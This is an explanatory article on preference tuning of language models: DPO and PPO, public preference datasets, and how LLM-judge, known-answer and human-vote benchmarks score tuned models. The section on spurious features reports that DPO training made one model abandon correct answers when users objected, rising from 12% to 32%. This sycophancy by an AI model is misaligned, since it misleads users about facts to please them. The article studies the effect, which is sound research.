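# Choosing Evaluation Benchmarks and Preference-Data Mixtures for Preference-Tuned Language Models

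## How preference data and benchmarks shape a tuned model

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example responses. In preference tuning, a developer collects prompts, obtains two responses to each, marks the better one, and trains the model to favour responses like it. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 all went through this stage (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*).

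How good a preference-tuned model appears depends largely on the choice of preference data and benchmarks. Choosing preference data means deciding which prompts to use, who or what writes and judges the responses, and in what proportions to mix the data. Benchmarks are fixed collections of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that most leading laboratories do not disclose their preference pairs. Public knowledge therefore comes from academic comparisons and from developers who publish everything, above all the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the Tülu and Olmo models.

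Preference tuning is often no longer the last step. The recipes for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both continue with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on tasks whose answers a program can check. But *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the pace and plot of a story as examples of what still needs human judgment because no program can check it. Preference tuning also gives RLVR a stronger starting model than SFT alone, according to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026).

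### One prompt through the pipeline

An SFT model can already answer the prompt "Explain in exactly two sentences why the sky is blue," if imperfectly. For preference tuning, the developer needs two responses to compare. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which both come from the SFT model. Newer datasets tend to draw on many models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) sampled four models from a pool for each prompt, and for some prompts they paired a response from their own SFT model with one from another model.

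Suppose response A explains the scattering of sunlight in two plain sentences, and response B gives the same explanation in five sentences with a bold heading. The label marking which response is preferred can come from three sources.

- **A human.** Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers talk with a model and pick one of two responses at every turn.
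- **An AI judge.** Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They averaged the ratings, took the top response as the chosen one, and drew the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.
- **A rule.** A program could count the sentences and reject B. Some rules ignore the text altogether: certain datasets take the forum post with more upvotes, and part of the Olmo 3 data simply treats the larger model's response as the better one.

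These sources can disagree about our pair. A crowdworker who likes detail may well prefer B.

Once the pair is labeled, training can proceed in two ways. The older method first trains a reward model to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one. The language model then writes new responses, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the language model to raise these scores, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model on the stored pairs, without a reward model or new responses.

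PPO takes more compute than DPO and seems to do slightly better. Ivison and colleagues ran both on five datasets from the same starting model, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. In that experiment, the choice of data mattered a good deal more than the algorithm. Under DPO alone, the average score ranged from 54.7 with the worst dataset to 61.0 with the best.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked

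DPO starts from a standard model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the reinforcement learning problem described above (maximise reward, with a penalty for drifting) has a known exact solution. Solving that solution for the reward gives

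$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses, depends only on the prompt. It cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except the probabilities two language models assign to the two responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

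The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given the prompt.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, normally the SFT model.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
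- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Each log-ratio is the logarithm of a fraction that compares the current model with the reference. Before training, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0. The sigmoid is then $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$.

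Suppose that after some training the chosen response A has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response B has one of −3. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write A, and about a twentieth as likely to write B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. The logistic function of 0.5 is about 0.62, so the loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$. The pair also has less influence on the next update, because its weight is now $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$, down from 0.5.

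The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same 0.47, even though the model would have become less likely to write either response. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers have improved, which is one reason developers need benchmarks.

Lambert and colleagues used a variant that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens (word pieces) in its response. This helps offset length bias, the tendency of people and AI judges to favour longer responses regardless of quality. The variant worked best in their trials.

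### The loss rewards any difference between the responses

The loss formula has no term for quality. If the chosen responses in a dataset are usually longer than the rejected ones, or usually have more bold headings, a model can lower its loss by writing longer responses or adding bold headings.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for a simplified model whose preferences are a weighted sum of response features. It splits the features into core ones, which determine the true preference, and spurious ones, which only accompany it. A spurious feature gains weight if it predicts the winner by itself or correlates with a core feature that does. Both conditions are properties of the distribution the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution does not remove the problem.

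The problem is easiest to see when one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Curci and colleagues show that if a feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p_c - p_r|$. If 90% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's have bold headings, the guess is right 80% of the time, regardless of the dataset's size.

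Curci and colleagues also checked real responses to grade-school maths problems. A simple classifier given only formatting features, not length, separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one; guessing gives 50%.) Models trained on data from a single pair gained less on benchmarks than models trained on judged responses from many writers. The researchers did not manipulate the formatting itself, so its part in the shortfall is a plausible inference.

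A model can learn a difference between chosen and rejected responses that isn't visible in the text. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, although the data contained no overt examples of this behavior. The larger model that wrote many of the chosen responses was far more prone to it than the small model that wrote the matching rejected ones. Training on only this part of the data gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected labels gave 0.6%. I find it hard to explain that reversal unless the loss passed on an unintended difference between the two models.

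### The main public datasets

Four public datasets come up often in this field: HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues), the Tülu 3 data (Lambert and colleagues), UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) and HelpSteer (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, in open-ended conversation | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers pick the more helpful response, or the more harmful one when trying to provoke harm |
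| UltraFeedback | 63,967 from six public collections | Four per prompt, from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4 scores four aspects of each response |
| HelpSteer | 10,459, about half from a contractor and the rest from templates | Four per prompt, from one NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters | About 200 US annotators rate each response on five attributes |
| Tülu 3 preference data | SFT prompts, real user chats, UltraFeedback prompts and prompts with added constraints | A pool of models, including Tülu 3's own SFT model | GPT-4o scores four aspects of each response |

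HelpSteer's annotators rated each response separately, so anyone who wants pairs has to build them from the ratings. Its successors come with responses already paired. *HelpSteer2* (2024) has about ten thousand pairs, and HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476, each compared directly by three to five people. The Tülu 3 mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs.

Cui and colleagues chose their 17 models partly to limit spurious features. They included models of several sizes from the same family, so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad responses.

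### Kinds of benchmark and their three uses

A ground-truth benchmark scores responses against known answers, unit tests or rules that a program can check. Examples are GSM8K for grade-school maths, HumanEval for code and IFEval for precise instructions. An LLM-judge benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 uses another language model to decide which of two responses is better, so its scores reflect that judge's biases. Safety benchmarks test whether a model avoids harmful output, and some also test whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench test the reward model itself, not the language model it helps to train.

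Developers use these tests to compare datasets, choose among saved versions of the model (checkpoints), and report results to outsiders. To compare datasets, they train a copy of the same SFT model on each one and compare the scores.

When developers compare models and choose the one with the highest benchmark score, that score partly reflects luck. It therefore overstates how good the model is and makes poor evidence in a report. To address this, Lambert and colleagues used a development suite of benchmarks to guide their decisions and a separate unseen suite whose scores they did not examine while developing the models. The unseen suite has no safety test, so it cannot be used to check whether the safety scores are inflated in the same way.

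### Why the two choices depend on each other

Different preference datasets improve different benchmark scores, so the best choice depends on which abilities matter most. Djuhera and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each of five public datasets with identical settings. A dataset of only coding pairs raised the HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7, the highest of the five, but lowered the score on a test of school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1. The Tülu 3 data gave the best score on IFEval and the best average over all 14 benchmarks. A general-purpose mixture called ORPO gave the best score on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic.

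Scores on some benchmarks hardly change, whatever preference data is used. When Ivison and colleagues compared 14 datasets, the best data raised instruction-following and truthfulness scores by more than 8 points, but no dataset changed factual knowledge scores by more than about a point. The 14 datasets would have looked nearly interchangeable on a suite made up mostly of knowledge tests.

The choice of benchmarks can even change whether a preference dataset appears to help or harm a model. Ivison and colleagues trained a model on 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two models. The trained model's average over six skill categories fell from 56.8 to 54.7, which makes the data look harmful. Nearly all the losses were in safety, where the score dropped from 91.8 to 67.3. The average of the other five categories rose from 49.8 to 52.2.

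In practice, preference data affects benchmark scores, which in turn guide the choice of data. Lambert and colleagues chose their final mixture largely because it had the highest average score on the development suite, though they also looked for strength in particular skills. The tests in that suite therefore helped determine which pairs went into the Tülu 3 data. Other developers who train on those pairs inherit that selection, whatever their own models are for.

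## What each kind of benchmark measures, and where they disagree

How a benchmark is scored matters if developers use it to decide which preference pairs to keep. Nearly all benchmarks score a response in one of four ways: a program compares it with a known answer, a program checks whether it follows an instruction, another language model judges it, or people vote on it. Preference tuning can greatly raise scores from model judges and human votes while barely changing scores from the program-based checks.

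### Known answers and checkable instructions

MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K has word problems, each with one correct number as its answer. The model writes a response, a program extracts the chosen letter or final number, and the score is the percentage that match the stored answers. Because the rest of the response isn't scored, a model can get full credit for reaching the right number by luck and none for a good explanation with a mistake in the last line.

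IFEval has about 540 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. If a prompt asked for an explanation of why the sky is blue in exactly two sentences, two sentences of nonsense would pass. IFBench works the same way with a different set of instructions.

These scores are repeatable, but they depend on settings that have little to do with the model's ability. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) ran one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with three chat templates (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's). Its average on LiveBench, a collection of tests with known answers, was 14.1 with one template and 3.8 with another. Changing how a different model sampled words moved its average between 16.6 and 19.5. A gap of a few points between two preference-tuned models therefore means little unless the tester used suitable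 templates and the same sampling settings for both.

### How an LLM judge produces a score

Most requests to a chatbot have no stored answer. MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard leave the verdict to a strong language model. In MT-Bench the judge grades each response out of ten. In AlpacaEval it compares the response with one from a fixed baseline model, over 805 instructions, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Arena-Hard also uses a baseline. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, describe the procedure:

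1. They started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo scored the prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. The researchers kept 500 high scorers, two from each of 250 topics, and most of these are technical problems.
2. The model under test answers every prompt. So does the baseline, an early version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0314).
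3. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer, reads the two responses, and gives one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".
4. The judge compares the same two responses again in the opposite order, because judges can favour a response for its position. This makes 1,000 judgments per model.
5. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the judgments into a strength for each model, and from that into a win rate against the baseline.
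6. To get an interval, a program draws new samples from the judgments, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the win rate 100 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

The Bradley-Terry model is the same one that underlies DPO, except that each model now has a strength $\beta$ where each response had a reward:

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma(\beta_{\text{model}} - \beta_{\text{baseline}})$$

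Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a win rate of 79.3%, which puts its strength 1.34 above the baseline's. Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 21.3%, which puts it 1.31 below. The difference of 2.65 implies that Claude would beat Llama about 93% of the time, although the judge never compared the two. That inference requires preferences to be transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C), but Feuer and colleagues point out that preferences between texts are not.

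The confidence intervals on the Arena-Hard leaderboard extend roughly two points each way, so GPT-4o's 79.2% is indistinguishable from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 79.3%. The intervals account only for sampling error in the judgments, but the ranking also depends on the procedure. When Feuer and colleagues changed its parts one at a time, the choice of baseline model and the wording of the judge's instructions affected the ranking most. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline and favours a middling one. A baseline that wins or loses almost every comparison reveals little about how the other models differ.

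More surprisingly, replacing the technical prompts with questions from forums such as AskHistorians hardly changed the ranking. Either the same models are good at both kinds of question, or the judge's scores depend mostly on something that has little to do with the subject.

How well a benchmark agrees with human votes also depends on which model is the judge. Li and colleagues compared each judge's ranking of 20 models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, using Spearman correlation, which is 100% when two rankings have the same order. The correlation was 93.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus and 70.5% with Llama 3 70B. Combining the two best judges gave 96.5%. GPT-4 Turbo also ranked five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than the voters did, and four Anthropic models an average of 0.8 places lower.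 These shifts are small, and with so few models they could be due to chance.

A benchmark can correlate highly with human rankings across very different models and still fail to tell similar ones apart. On 20 models ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, MT-Bench had a correlation of 89.9% with the human ranking, yet its confidence intervals separated only 22.6% of the pairs. AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2% and Arena-Hard 87.4%. Two versions of one model, tuned on slightly different preference data, will usually be much closer together than these 20 are.

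### Human votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, collects the votes that these judges are meant to predict. Visitors type their own prompts, compare responses from two models without knowing which models they are, and can declare a tie. A Bradley-Terry fit over all these comparisons gives each model a score, so two models can be ranked against each other even if they were never compared directly.

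Collecting votes is too slow for most decisions about preference data. LMArena (2025) requires at least 1,000 votes before it treats a model's score as stable, so a developer comparing 20 data mixtures would need at least 20,000 votes. Running Arena-Hard instead costs about $20 per model.

### Adjusting scores for length and style

Because of length bias, a developer could raise a model's score on the original AlpacaEval by making its responses longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. For each model, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model, and the difference in length between the model's response and the baseline's. The adjusted win rate is the average prediction with the effect of length removed. The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93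 to 0.98.

Style control extends this idea to formatting. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is a list of differences in style between the two responses, and $\gamma$ holds the estimated effect of each one on the verdict. For length, Li and colleagues start from the difference in tokens divided by the total. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives about 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 tokens. The other differences are in headers, bold text and lists. After the fit, the ranking uses only the strengths $\beta$, which estimate how the models would compare if they all wrote in the same style.

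To see whether the adjustment works, Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style and scored each version on Arena-Hard.

| Instruction to the model | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

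Style control eliminated the nine-point gain from asking for detail. But it seems to overcorrect for markdown. The heavily formatted version scored only 0.4 points above the default without style control, and 6.8 points below it with style control. One likely reason is that $\gamma$ is an average over many models, and this model benefited less from markdown than the average implies.

A regression of this kind also cannot distinguish padding from useful content, so when a question needs a long answer, the adjustment removes some of the credit the answer deserved. The adjusted score can also still be gamed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one model's length-controlled AlpacaEval score between 23% and 29% just by changing the length the model was told to aim for.

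Style also strongly affects human votes. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, adjusted its leaderboard for length, headers, bold text and lists. According to the copy of its post on the Arena site, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added a control for emotional tone (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*) because newer models on the site appeared more expressive. Each control covers only the features it measures, so preference tuning can still exploit others.

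### Do judges reward style over substance?

Feuer and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on LLM judges. They first compared eight strong models' scores on two benchmarks that use known answers (LiveBench and HELM) and two that use preferences (Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena). The table gives the correlations between the benchmarks, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the sample size using the Fisher transformation.

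| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

Each benchmark agrees best with the other one of its type, which suggests a pattern, but eight models are too few to establish it. The intervals for 0.40 and 0.81 overlap over most of their range. Choosing only strong models also tends to lower correlations, because the differences between those models are small. The paper's abstract claims that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, but these figures can't support a claim that strong.

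In their second experiment, they tested what determines a judge's overall preference. They told each judge to rate every response on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, and then to give an overall preference. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between the models' scores on each criterion and their overall scores was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

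The same judge produced all the ratings in one reply, so a good overall impression could have raised every one of them and inflated the 0.999. A factor analysis of 12,000 judgments in the paper's appendix supports this reading. Correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on a single underlying factor, which the researchers named "quality". Style may well drive the verdict, but a judge that based its verdict mainly on correctness and then rated the style of correct answers generously could produce similar numbers.

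The third experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed the responses directly. They made the same kind of change to every answer from their top-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers again.

| Change to every response | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, jeering tone | 96% |

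The changes differ in size, though. In one example, a long plan for building a chatbot, the "wrong" version reverses a single sentence about formatting data, while the sarcastic version rewrites the whole answer to mock the user. Most people would dislike the mockery but might forgive one bad sentence in a long plan. A fairer test would compare a sarcastic answer with one that is wrong throughout. Even so, a 13% penalty for an important error in every response is small, and a developer who relied on this score could easily miss a decline in accuracy.

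Judges penalize some superficial tricks. When researchers added references to a model's answers to make them look authoritative, the model's score fell by almost half.

All the judges in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and benchmarks have since moved to newer ones. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* used five judges, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. *JudgeArena* (2026) offers an open-weight default judge, tuned for accuracy and cost, and can estimate ratings without a fixed baseline. A newer judge could be more accurate and still underweight factual errors. The usual check, agreement with human votes, would not reveal this weakness if voters share it. Repeating the altered-response test on newer judges would be more informative, and the original test cost only about $25 in fees.

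Human preference is arguably also a goal in its own right. People use a chatbot by reading what it writes, so a clear layout and a civil tone are part of a good response. A low correlation between Arena-Hard and HELM shows at most that they measure different things. But voters who don't know the answer to a question may be unable to tell a confident error from a fact. Training on human preferences can also make a model less safe, as happened when Ivison and colleagues trained one on Chatbot Arena votes.

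### What preference tuning did to each score

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to measure substance directly. It combines 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, has 152,380 questions, and reports separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. These labels are rough, since "world knowledge" includes maths, coding and reasoning, and nearly half of the safety questions come from BBQ, a test of social bias. The instruction-following score depends on only 740 questions.

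They then ran DPO with UltraFeedback on three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained with SFT on a different dataset. Each cell shows the score before and after DPO.

| SFT dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu SFT mix | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
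| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO produced large gains on Arena-Hard, especially for the Magpie model, which rose 22.8 points. World knowledge fell by one to two points in all three cases, with a margin of error of about half a point on each score. The changes in instruction following are too small to interpret, given a margin of about 3.5 points on each score. Safety improved clearly only for the Magpie model, by five points. The Magpie model therefore did improve, but by much less than its Arena-Hard gain suggests.

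The UltraChat row needs some caution because elsewhere the paper lists the same model with an Arena-Hard score of 4.4 before DPO, not 9.2, and a safety score of 46.8 after DPO, not 48.5. With the second set of figures, safety fell from before DPO to after it.

Results were similar with other training algorithms. When applied to the UltraChat model, DPO and four alternatives all raised its Arena-Hard score, from 4.4 to between 10.6 and 15.7. None of the five improved all three SOS-Bench scores. World knowledge went from 23.2 to between 21.3 and 23.6, and instruction following went from 41.4 to between 38.6 and 42.9.

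Part of the Arena-Hard gain may come from the preference data. GPT-4 labelled the responses in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judges Arena-Hard, so the tuned model may have learned the preferences of the model family that later judged it. The researchers used only one preference dataset, so their results cannot show how much this contributed. A developer can reduce this risk by judging with a model from a different family than the one that labelled the training pairs.

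Larger and more varied SFT datasets were associated with higher scores on all three parts of SOS-Bench, but not on Arena-Hard. A developer who used only Arena-Hard would therefore tend to overrate the benefits of preference tuning and underrate those of better SFT data.

### Selective submission to human-vote leaderboards

Another weakness of human-vote leaderboards is that a company can test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4. Most of these researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, as the paper acknowledges.

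The team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to show how much luck can affect such a choice. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of around 11. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 16 points too high on average.

The size of the effect in practice is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and notes that the two identical copies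 had overlapping intervals.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as inflation. If the variants really differ, choosing the best one finds a model that voters like more, which LMArena regards as a benefit. New votes after release remove only the part of the model's lead that was due to luck. The rest may still come from traits that please voters but have little value elsewhere.

Llama 4 was an extreme case. Willison (2025) quotes a statement that the version of Maverick Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

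The rules have since become stricter. LMArena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena (2026) requires written confirmation that the tested model is identical to the one the company will release, and removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ. It also publishes a rank spread, the range of places a model could occupy given the uncertainty in all the scores. Companies may still test many variants privately, and Arena presents this as a normal part of development.

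Access to Chatbot Arena data can also give a company an advantage. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the result does not show what would happen in human votes. That objection is fair, but the result still matters to anyone who uses Arena-Hard to choose training data. The benchmark's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, and a dataset can raise a model's score just by resembling them.

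### What each kind of score can support

| Kind of benchmark | What it can show about a preference-tuned model | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers (MMLU, GSM8K) | Whether tuning improved or damaged knowledge and problem-solving | Whether people will find the responses clear, complete or pleasant to read |
| Program-checked instructions (IFEval, IFBench) | Whether the model obeys explicit limits on length, format or wording | Whether an obedient response is also true or useful |
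| LLM judge (MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard) | Whether open-ended responses have moved closer to the judge's preferences, and roughly to those of voters | Whether the gain comes from content, style or a judge related to the one that labelled the data |
| Human votes (Chatbot Arena, now Arena) | Which models visitors prefer on prompts of their own | Whether the responses are correct or safe, and how much a high score owes to the private testing of many variants |

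## Choosing a varied set of benchmarks and combining their scores

Developers usually run several benchmarks on each candidate model and compare the averages. The ranking of preference datasets can then depend on the averaging method as well as on the choice of benchmarks.

### Five datasets on fourteen benchmarks

Djuhera and colleagues compared the five datasets on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, after the same SFT. All 14 of their benchmarks have known answers or unit tests. They call the Tülu 3 preference data TuluDPO, and Code-Preference-Pairs is the coding dataset. The table shows Llama's results, averaged within each of the paper's six skill groups.

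| Skill and benchmarks | SFT only | TuluDPO | ORPO | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Code-Preference-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA, GPQA) | 41.4 | 44.7 | 43.0 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Reasoning (ARC-C, BBH, MuSR) | 45.6 | 46.8 | 47.5 | 46.3 | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| Commonsense (HellaSwag, WinoGrande) | 68.4 | 70.1 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 72.5 | 80.4 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 69.9 |
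| Maths (GSM8K, MATH) | 44.1 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| Code (HumanEval, HumanEval+) | 50.6 | 56.8 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.6 |
| Mean of all 14 | 50.09 | 53.96 | 52.09 | 51.39 | 50.44 | 50.16 |

TuluDPO scores highest on the full suite, but a developer who ran only the three reasoning tests and GSM8K would have chosen ORPO, which scores 56.1 on those tests to TuluDPO's 55.0. On WinoGrande alone, the model without preference tuning scores highest.

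The overall mean is most misleading for Code-Preference-Pairs. This dataset raised scores on the two code tests by an average of 10 points and lowered those on the other twelve by an average of 1.6, so the overall mean barely changed, from 50.09 to 50.16. Changes on the other twelve tests also varied widely, including a gain of 9.3 on TruthfulQA and a loss of 9.9 on ARC-C, the school science test.

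The order changes somewhat for Qwen. TuluDPO is still first, with 59.56, but Code-Preference-Pairs (58.11) moves ahead of HelpSteer (57.02). ORPO's lead over UltraFeedback shrinks from 0.70 points to 0.13, and UltraFeedback has the best reasoning average. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs raised the code score by 10.8 points without lowering the average on the other twelve tests, and ARC-C even rose by 0.3. A side effect seen on one model may therefore be absent on another of similar size.

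Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. TuluDPO had the highest mean of the five datasets on all six, and Code-Preference-Pairs had the highest HumanEval score. Second place is unclear for five of the models, because UltraFeedback ranks second in the paper's summary table but ORPO ranks second in its detailed tables.

TuluDPO had some advantages in this comparison. Every model trained for the same number of epochs, so those trained on TuluDPO's roughly 270,000 pairs took far more steps than those trained on the much smaller HelpSteer. The evaluation suite used to develop the Tülu 3 mixture also included several of these benchmarks, such as IFEval and GSM8K.

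### What variety adds

A varied suite covers more skills and can reveal losses as well as gains. None of the fourteen tests above measures safety, so they would not have shown the 24-point fall in safety that Ivison and colleagues found after training on Chatbot Arena votes.

Variety also makes it harder for a model to score well by learning one task format. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested this in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper. They examined seven public models tuned for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which a model must fix a reported bug in a code repository so that the project's tests pass. These models learned from records of such fixes, not from preference pairs, but a developer who chooses preference data using a single benchmark faces the same risk.

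In the standard version of SWE-bench, 46% of the tasks come from Django, a web framework. The researchers therefore built three other tests from Django's code, which ask a model to write a method from its description, complete a half-written method, or repair a broken one. Models that had become better at working with code repositories in general should have improved on these tests too. A fourth test, LiveCodeBench, has self-contained programming problems.

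All seven models gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench. On the other four tests, their scores fell in 18 of 28 comparisons, and no model improved on all four. In the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 13 points on SWE-bench while its score for completing methods fell from 51.0 to 2.2, partly because it stopped following instructions about the output.

Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the gains did not transfer, but the effect may have depended on the task. In their table, six of the seven models improved at writing methods, by 0.3 to 4.7 points, and six of the seven got worse at completing and repairing them. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller changes could be noise.

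The researchers also fine-tuned two Qwen coding models on one Django task at a time. Scores on the trained task rose in all six cases, by 5 to 23 points, but scores on the other tests fell in 13 of 18 comparisons. A developer who checked only the trained task would have missed these declines.

### Finding redundant benchmarks

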